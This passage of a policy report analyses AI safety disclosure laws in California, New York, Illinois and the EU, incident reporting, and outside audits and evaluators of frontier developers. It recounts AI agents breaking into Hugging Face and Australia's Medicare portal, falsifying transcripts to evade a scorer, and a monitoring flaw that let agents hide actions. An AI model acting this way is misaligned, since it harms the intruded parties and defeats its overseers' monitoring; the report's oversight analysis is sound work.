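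The first assumption fails when a rule doesn't match its purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs a way to search its training data. AB 2013 requires the company to disclose only whether its datasets contain protected material. Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services and acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted work. Even if this complies with the law, it doesn't tell the novelist whether Google used her book.

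This criticism applies fully to safety reports. A developer could satisfy a duty to publish "a summary of safety tests" with two sentences that would not help an official decide whether to restrict the model. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with each objective and working out the minimum information it requires. The same method would work for safety, starting with the decisions a regulator has to make.

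American food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, are not always accurate. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Checking disclosures about training data would be harder, because outsiders usually can't tell from a model's answers what it was trained on.

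Safety test results are easier to check than claims about training data, since an outsider with access to the model can rerun the tests, as CAISI did when it reproduced two of Z.ai's results. But claims about internal use, past incidents or the reasons for a decision are just as hard to verify as training data claims, because the evidence stays inside the company. AB 2013's weak enforcement is also less of a guide to safety disclosure, because that law names no agency to enforce it, while SB 53 gives the job to the attorney general. The attorney general still needs people who can judge developers' answers.

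The argument about behaviour applies least well to safety reports. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers can read long disclosures about data, or that they can find a product made differently, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. A safety report's most important reader is an official, who can ask for expert help and doesn't need a rival product to switch to. Disclosure can also change how a company works internally. After the 2024 index, Wan and colleagues found that companies had set up internal processes for reporting on transparency.

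But their warning about evasion does apply. When American law required food makers to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for makers than missing a trace. AI developers might similarly label every new model "high risk". This would be cautious if strong safeguards came with the label. Without them, the label would put little burden on the company, and officials could no longer use it to identify which models to worry about.

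A regulator can also do more with a warning than a consumer can, but only if it has the legal power to act. If the law lets a regulator collect reports but not demand further tests or restrict a model, a developer can fully disclose a serious danger and continue as before.

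## What the laws require and how much detail they demand

Four sets of rules now govern much of what frontier developers must disclose about safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their core elements are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, found that all nine include a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. The rules differ in how much a company has to write about each element, and in most places a developer could comply with a document from which an official would learn very little.

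SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became the model for the other two states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the first version, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced that version with a text close to California's, which is hardly more specific about what a safety report must contain.

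Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) and takes effect in stages. Large developers must register with the state from 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a company that doesn't sign the code may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

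In the table, the quoted words are the ones that set the level of detail.

| Field | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or others the Commission designates |
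| Framework | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | "describes in detail how" it "handles" them | Same as California | Full text to the AI Office; "a summarised version" for the public, if necessary |
| Model report | "summaries" of assessments and results | "summaries" | "summaries" in a "machine-readable format" | "detailed justification" to the AI Office; "high-level descriptions" for the public |
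| Internal use | "a summary of any assessment", every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Similar to New York | No separate regular summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Redaction | "character and justification" of each cut | Same | Same | Public version may omit sensitive details |
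| Audit | None | None | Every year | No general yearly audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report, and about which harms

All three states count the computing power used for later training as well as for the original run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by building on a smaller model. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish a short report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break SB 53 without risking that law's civil penalty.

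Outsiders usually can't measure how much computing power a company used, so they may not know whether the law covers it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar rule. In both states, a company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Neither state requires the statement to list the company's models, although the agencies can ask for more information.

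The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, so a report that used only its definition could leave out an attack that killed 100 people. This helps explain why developers have written separate documents for the state laws.

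The laws also make an exception for information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model. A developer might use this exception to leave out a test in which its model repeated published laboratory advice. This is reasonable for a single fact, but a model can also help by choosing the right facts and putting them in order, and the laws don't settle whether that counts as the same information.

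CSIS notes that the EU's list of harms also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law does.

### A framework with no thresholds in it

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, security, incidents and internal use. Read literally, this lets a company describe how it sets thresholds without disclosing any. A minimal framework of ten short paragraphs might comply. In one, the company could say that its experts decide case by case whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, and in another that they then apply whatever safeguards they consider suitable.

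The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes it more attractive to promise expert judgement instead of specific tests. An official could prove that the developer missed a promised test, but would struggle to prove that its experts had failed to use their judgement.

New York's law requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same topics. A lawyer for the state could argue that ten short paragraphs are not detailed and that a developer can't handle a threshold it hasn't set. The new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could define "in detail" without new legislation.

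California has less room to do this. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) express power to make rules only for recognising federal incident-reporting standards. If a developer published a nearly empty framework, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it wasn't a "compliant document". The statute offers some support for that argument, since the legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary and told courts to interpret the law liberally. But a court could reply that legislators chose the word "approaches" when they could have chosen a stronger one.

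Developers must publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This gives outsiders a record of changes, which Stelling and colleagues found missing from some voluntary frameworks. But a company could weaken a safeguard and release a model under the revised framework before it has to disclose or justify the change.

### A model report in four sentences

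Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these facts would help an official decide whether the model is dangerous.

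Large developers must add "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their framework. A company might comply with four sentences saying that it assessed the model for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, that the results were below its thresholds, that one outside organisation took part, and that it applied the safeguards in its framework. A reader would learn nothing about the tests, the scores, the test conditions or what result would have stopped the release.

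The main protection against such a report is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If one test had gone badly, the sentence about the results could mislead readers even if every word was accurate. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it works better against false reassurance than against vagueness.

The leading developers already publish far more than SB 53 requires. The law accepts a system card in place of a separate report, and it encourages but does not require companies to follow the industry's best practices. Its minimum will probably matter most for companies that have published little, and if a leading company decides to publish less.

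Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". If every company used the same fields, an official could sort models by test, score or number of attempts. But the law doesn't prescribe any fields, so a developer could put the same four sentences in a data file.

The three laws also leave a gap in timing, because they require a report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. They require no public report for a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2 or the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The developer's own framework must also explain when a model has changed enough to require a new report, so a dispute like Google's over the word "material" could easily recur.

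### What the states learn about internal use

The state laws rely on confidential summaries for models that stay inside a company. A large developer in California must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports.

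The shortest summary might be one sentence saying that the company had assessed its internal use during the quarter and considered the risk low. It wouldn't have to name the models, describe what they could reach on the company's network or give the number of staff using them. The word "any" may also mean that a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. That company would probably still be breaking the law, since its framework has to explain how it assesses this risk and the company must follow it.

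New York's office must approve any schedule other than the quarterly one, so it can refuse a yearly report. It can also share the summaries with other agencies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials share incident reports and employees' reports, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must also restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". California's attorney general is the only official who can sue under the law, but it is unclear how easily they could see these summaries, which are the documents most likely to reveal a problem with an unreleased model.

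### What Europe's AI Office sees and what the public sees

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) separates confidential from public information more clearly than the state laws do. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter. A developer that signs the chapter gives its full framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

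In that confidential report, the developer must give a "detailed justification" for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Developers' public reports often don't address the similar question of what would change the company's mind. For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An expert could read them to see whether a biology test required planning or only recall, which readers of Anthropic's 2025 report could not tell.

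The duty to publish is much weaker. Companies must publish a summarised version of the framework and model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed are exempt. A developer can therefore publish nothing if it can show that publication isn't necessary, and otherwise perhaps only a single page.

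The code's separate transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models. Companies that sign it keep documentation for businesses that build on their models and for the AI Office, which receives it on request, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. They don't have to share it with the public. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, criticises this in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* and wants public reporting for readers other than policymakers.

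A European official can thus demand much more than an American one, while a European researcher might see less than SB 53 guarantees. The European arrangement is better for deciding whether to restrict a model, because the detail reaches the people who have to decide. However, if the AI Office misread a developer's justification, few people outside the office and the company could point out the mistake.

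### Redactions, audits and penalties

The state laws let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A note reading "test results, removed to protect trade secrets" might meet the description requirement. Readers would then know that test results were missing but could not judge whether publishing them would reveal a trade secret.

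SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES an express right to see the unredacted text of the documents that developers publish. The attorney general would presumably have to suspect that a redaction was improper, then use general investigative powers to obtain the full text. The redaction clause covers only published documents, so a developer that blacked out part of a confidential filing, such as an incident report to the state, would need some other legal basis.

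Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. Legislators added outside assessments to drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then removed them from both, according to CSIS. Under SB 315, the auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the developer "substantially complied". Since the audit concerns compliance with the law, a company with an empty framework could pass by following that framework. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. It may ask for access to the report, but one clause makes that access subject to redactions, while another protects any unredacted copies "in the possession of" state officials. So it is unclear whether officials can insist on the full version.

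The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's would be $300 million, or 3%. The state penalties apply to each violation, but the laws don't explain how to count violations, so a developer that left out one required summary for six months may have committed one or many. A public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine, especially if its business customers care about safety, but an attorney general would have to be willing to bring one.

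### Whether the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins were reportable

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, so both cases are a test of its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition, which New York and Illinois copied, covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes to them or theft of them, if someone dies or is injured as a result
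- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception

Nobody reported a death or injury in the Hugging Face attack, so the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. The provision on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. The attack was an autonomous cyberattack, which is among the conduct the law lists. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the damage passes 50 casualties or $1 billion, and no public account of the attack describes anything close to that. Someone could argue that any harm from the listed conduct is enough, but the thresholds would then have very little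 effect.

Deception is the most likely ground for requiring a report. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts while testing ways to hide their actions from the automatic scorer. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not trying to provoke deceit. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and isn't a control or a monitor. It could also dispute whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, since its models are far less likely to behave this way in the software the public uses, but that argument is weak because the law covers risks from internal use. The attack was probably reportable, though a company that wanted to stay silent would have had a defensible case.

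The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the law doesn't specify how much the developer has to know for that to count as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, a report would have been due by 4 August. If the alert of 27 June already amounted to discovery, the deadline was 12 July, the second day of the attack. The deadline could also be later, because the ground for reporting is deception and OpenAI may have learned of the falsified transcripts only when people examined them after the attack.

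New York's wording is better on this point. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident from the moment they learn enough to support "a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. If the Act had been in force and OpenAI already had reason to believe the attack met the definition, its deadline would have been about 23 July.

The 24-hour rule probably didn't apply, because it covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A report under this rule goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES.

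The Medicare case was probably not reportable, because nothing published so far shows that OpenAI's agent deceived OpenAI, although it did get past the Australian agency's barriers. If the agent did deceive OpenAI, the company's deadline to report would have been 27 August, 15 days after its security team had a record of the case. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September. Even a prompt report to California would not have warned Australia, because none of the three state laws requires the developer to notify the victim.

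These laws would therefore not require a developer to report a break-in at a foreign government's health insurer, as long as the model didn't trick its own developer and nobody was hurt. They also don't require a report when a frontier model's weights are stolen, until someone is injured. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, so legislators had wording available that would have covered more.

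The EU code fits these cases better. It has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a reporting deadline of five days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would be 25 July. It is less clear how the code applies to a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to put on the European market.

A report can also be on time and contain little. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have written that on 11 July models in an internal test used deception against its monitoring and gained access to another company's servers. That sentence omits the model's name, the warnings in May and June, the safeguards that were off, the number of agents and the repairs. A developer may amend its report when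 it learns more, but the law doesn't require it to.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first evidence may come from Cal OES's annual report to the legislature, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised and combined information. Most readers will guess which incident is meant if the report lists only one from July. If it lists none, legislators will have good reason to ask about the definition of an incident.

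### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence of enforcement in California. The best-known accusation, made by the Midas Project against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, depends on a sentence in OpenAI's framework, and the attorney general has not announced any action on it. If the case went to court, a judge might have to decide whether ambiguity in a framework counts for or against the company that wrote it. That decision would affect how every developer drafts its promises.

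Employees may be the state's best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it. But these protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice agents reaching the internet might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. Illinois has similar protections, while CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has none.

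New York and Illinois will fund supervision by having large developers share the cost of running the states' reporting systems. Each company's share could be substantial if few qualify, but the agencies need expert staff to read technical reports. SB 53 contains no comparable fee.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent information requests that month. It can also gain access to a model and recall one from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that gives an uninformative answer can therefore expect a follow-up question and, ultimately, an inspection of the model. No American state law in force gives officials a comparable right to inspect a model.

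In September 2026 an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry isn't a finding that any company did wrong. The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection law and can act against deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised a safeguard it didn't have could face a federal case. A phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to prove deceptive.

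### Federal promises without legal force

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

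The accord could still gain some legal force through state law. If a developer included the promise of an outside auditor in its SB 53 framework, it would have to keep that promise or risk a penalty. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the company to leave the accord out of the framework, so officials would have reason to ask about its absence.

Federal testing is also voluntary. According to CSIS, the April release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws, led the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release. The executive order that followed in June only set up a way for willing companies to give the government early access. NIST's AI centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as it had earlier with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House had not yet published its framework for cyber testing when CBS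 News looked into it. California officials can't rely on a federal test if they don't know what it involved or what result would have worried the testers.

The federal government can also restrict a model without any disclosure law. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Such an order can take effect far faster than a lawsuit under SB 53, but the public has no right to see the evidence behind it, unlike the contents of a transparency report.

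The federal government may yet override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace them with a light national framework. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. In Illinois, the federal rule would also have to require equivalent independent audits.

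CSIS regards the state laws as useful experiments for a national one, but observes that the laws that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did, while heavier proposals failed. This limits what legislators can learn from the experiments. If companies comply easily with SB 53, legislators still will not know whether a stricter rule would have been too burdensome.

### California's next steps

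In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat many of these gaps as decisions that California still has to make. They describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. Their open questions include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect the first answers to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

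Their phrase describes the aim better than it describes SB 53, which relies heavily on trust and has few means of verification: confidential summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers and a lawsuit. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The Hugging Face case supports their concern about incidents, because a lawyer could argue either way about whether the year's most serious AI break-in had to be reported.

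Three contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which runs the reporting system. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. They don't discredit its analysis, and Chen's move may help some of its ideas reach the officials who apply the law.

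California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation eight days after the Carnegie report and two months after Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose further measures. Varona (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, and that they aim to close a federal oversight "gap". Standards would be a larger change than more detailed reports, because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and only requires it to follow them, whereas a state standard could limit how high those thresholds can be.

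Emergency powers would address a different weakness in SB 53, which penalizes violations but provides no way to stop a dangerous model. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory shutdown mechanisms, so the industry may resist the idea less this time. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Even with the power to suspend a model, an official would still need better evidence than a four-sentence summary.

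## Who checks what developers say

A developer could answer every question in the law and still be wrong about its own models, as Anthropic was during the eleven-month gap in its classifier. It could also leave out a bad result without readers noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. A detailed report is easier to check than a vague one, but someone outside the company still has to test the model or examine the evidence to verify it.

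### Four kinds of check

Outsiders check developers in four main ways, which need different access and miss different things.

| Kind of check | Access it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | The model, with safeguards off as well as on, and enough time | Abilities and weaknesses that the developer's own tests missed | Internal use of the model, and later changes to it |
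| Review of the developer's evidence | Unredacted reports, internal documents, and staff who can answer questions | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Problems on which the company has gathered no evidence |
| Audit of compliance with the safety framework | Dated records of tests and decisions, and the framework in force at the time | Broken promises, such as a late or missing test | Whether the promises were strong enough |
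| Evaluators inside the company | Systems, training records and colleagues, much as an employee has them | Problems in training and internal use that no report mentions | Whatever the company keeps from them, or they have no time to read |

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much trust an audit deserves, since this can differ even between audits of the same kind. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the organisation as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

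The paper recommends AAL-1, which it calls the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so for now a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed. Several of its contributors work for evaluators such as METR, which would gain work from the paper's proposals, but they have no obvious reason to understate what auditors can do.

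The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse when a key assumption stops being true. For example, an assessment of the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not automatically cover the August version, which had the same name.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The outer filter for biological content was off, but the model could still refuse requests. On the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the later version scored 52.0%, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. It also outscored every human expert who had taken the test, although the experts often answered only some of the questions.

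SecureBio reported a margin of error of ±0.3 percentage points for the virology score, which probably covers only the variation between runs. The usual formula for 322 questions gives a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points.

The results were harder to interpret when the model had to use software tools, because it often refused. In a task about getting DNA orders past safety screening, it partly or completely refused in 23% of runs, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those runs. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would think the model was safer than it was.

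Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. The models usually answered dangerous questions with general advice, but sometimes refused less firmly when given an innocent-sounding reason. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically, so it was unsure whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

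This evaluation measured the model's ability much better than its safety in use. SecureBio had a week and no filter to test, so it drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the released model would refuse requests.

Because SecureBio published its own account, readers can check OpenAI's system card against it. A faithful summary would mention the partial answers inside refusals and the lack of systematic jailbreak testing, as well as the high scores. Saying only that the model consistently recognised high-risk prompts would be true but misleading. OpenAI has published inconvenient outside results before, including Irregular's on GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers shouldn't have to depend on a developer's willingness to do so. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its work with the company, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. If Anthropic refused, nobody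 outside could make the comparison.

### Reviews and compliance audits

A reviewer of a developer's evidence needs access to its employees and documents more than to its model. For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

METR later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and way of dividing up the answers. The review already took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.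 METR found the argument weak, which doesn't prove that the risk was high.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks only whether the company did what it promised. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and discovered the delay itself, but an auditor with dated records could have found it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with industry best practice as well as with their own policies, so following an almost empty framework would not be enough.

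Outside checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments are still uncommon. OpenAI arranged four outside assessments in November 2026, but none of them examines whether it keeps its own commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Illinois will require an annual compliance audit from 2028.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and have some of the access its staff have. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to attack the system that monitors its agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new flaws, including one that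 agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

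On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

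Infobae also reports that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator must have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, doesn't clearly meet the independence condition. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it and has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. New evaluators also lack full freedom to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models work.

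OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
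| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that stay inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and the engagements are short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had outlined. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase and says they also support its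 commitments under the White House accord.

Even narrow access can be useful, as the flaws found in OpenAI's monitoring showed. But if METR finds no problems in its new assignment, officials should treat that as evidence about one training run. It would reveal little about OpenAI's other models or whether the company follows its framework.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

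### Attestation

An independent body can examine evidence that the public can't see, then issue an attestation confirming that it did so and stating what it concluded. Under the STREAM standard, developers can already provide an attestation in place of dangerous details about a test.

METR reviewed the full text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR (2026) considered these labels mostly appropriate, but noted that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. Readers still didn't know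 what the passages said, but they had better reason to believe that Anthropic wasn't using the redactions to hide a danger.

An attestation can also be as short as one sentence. The one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

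In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that in October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said its models had not reached its threshold of two years of progress in one. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought METR's report suggested that they had. The wide range leaves room for doubt, and an estimate for October doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August.

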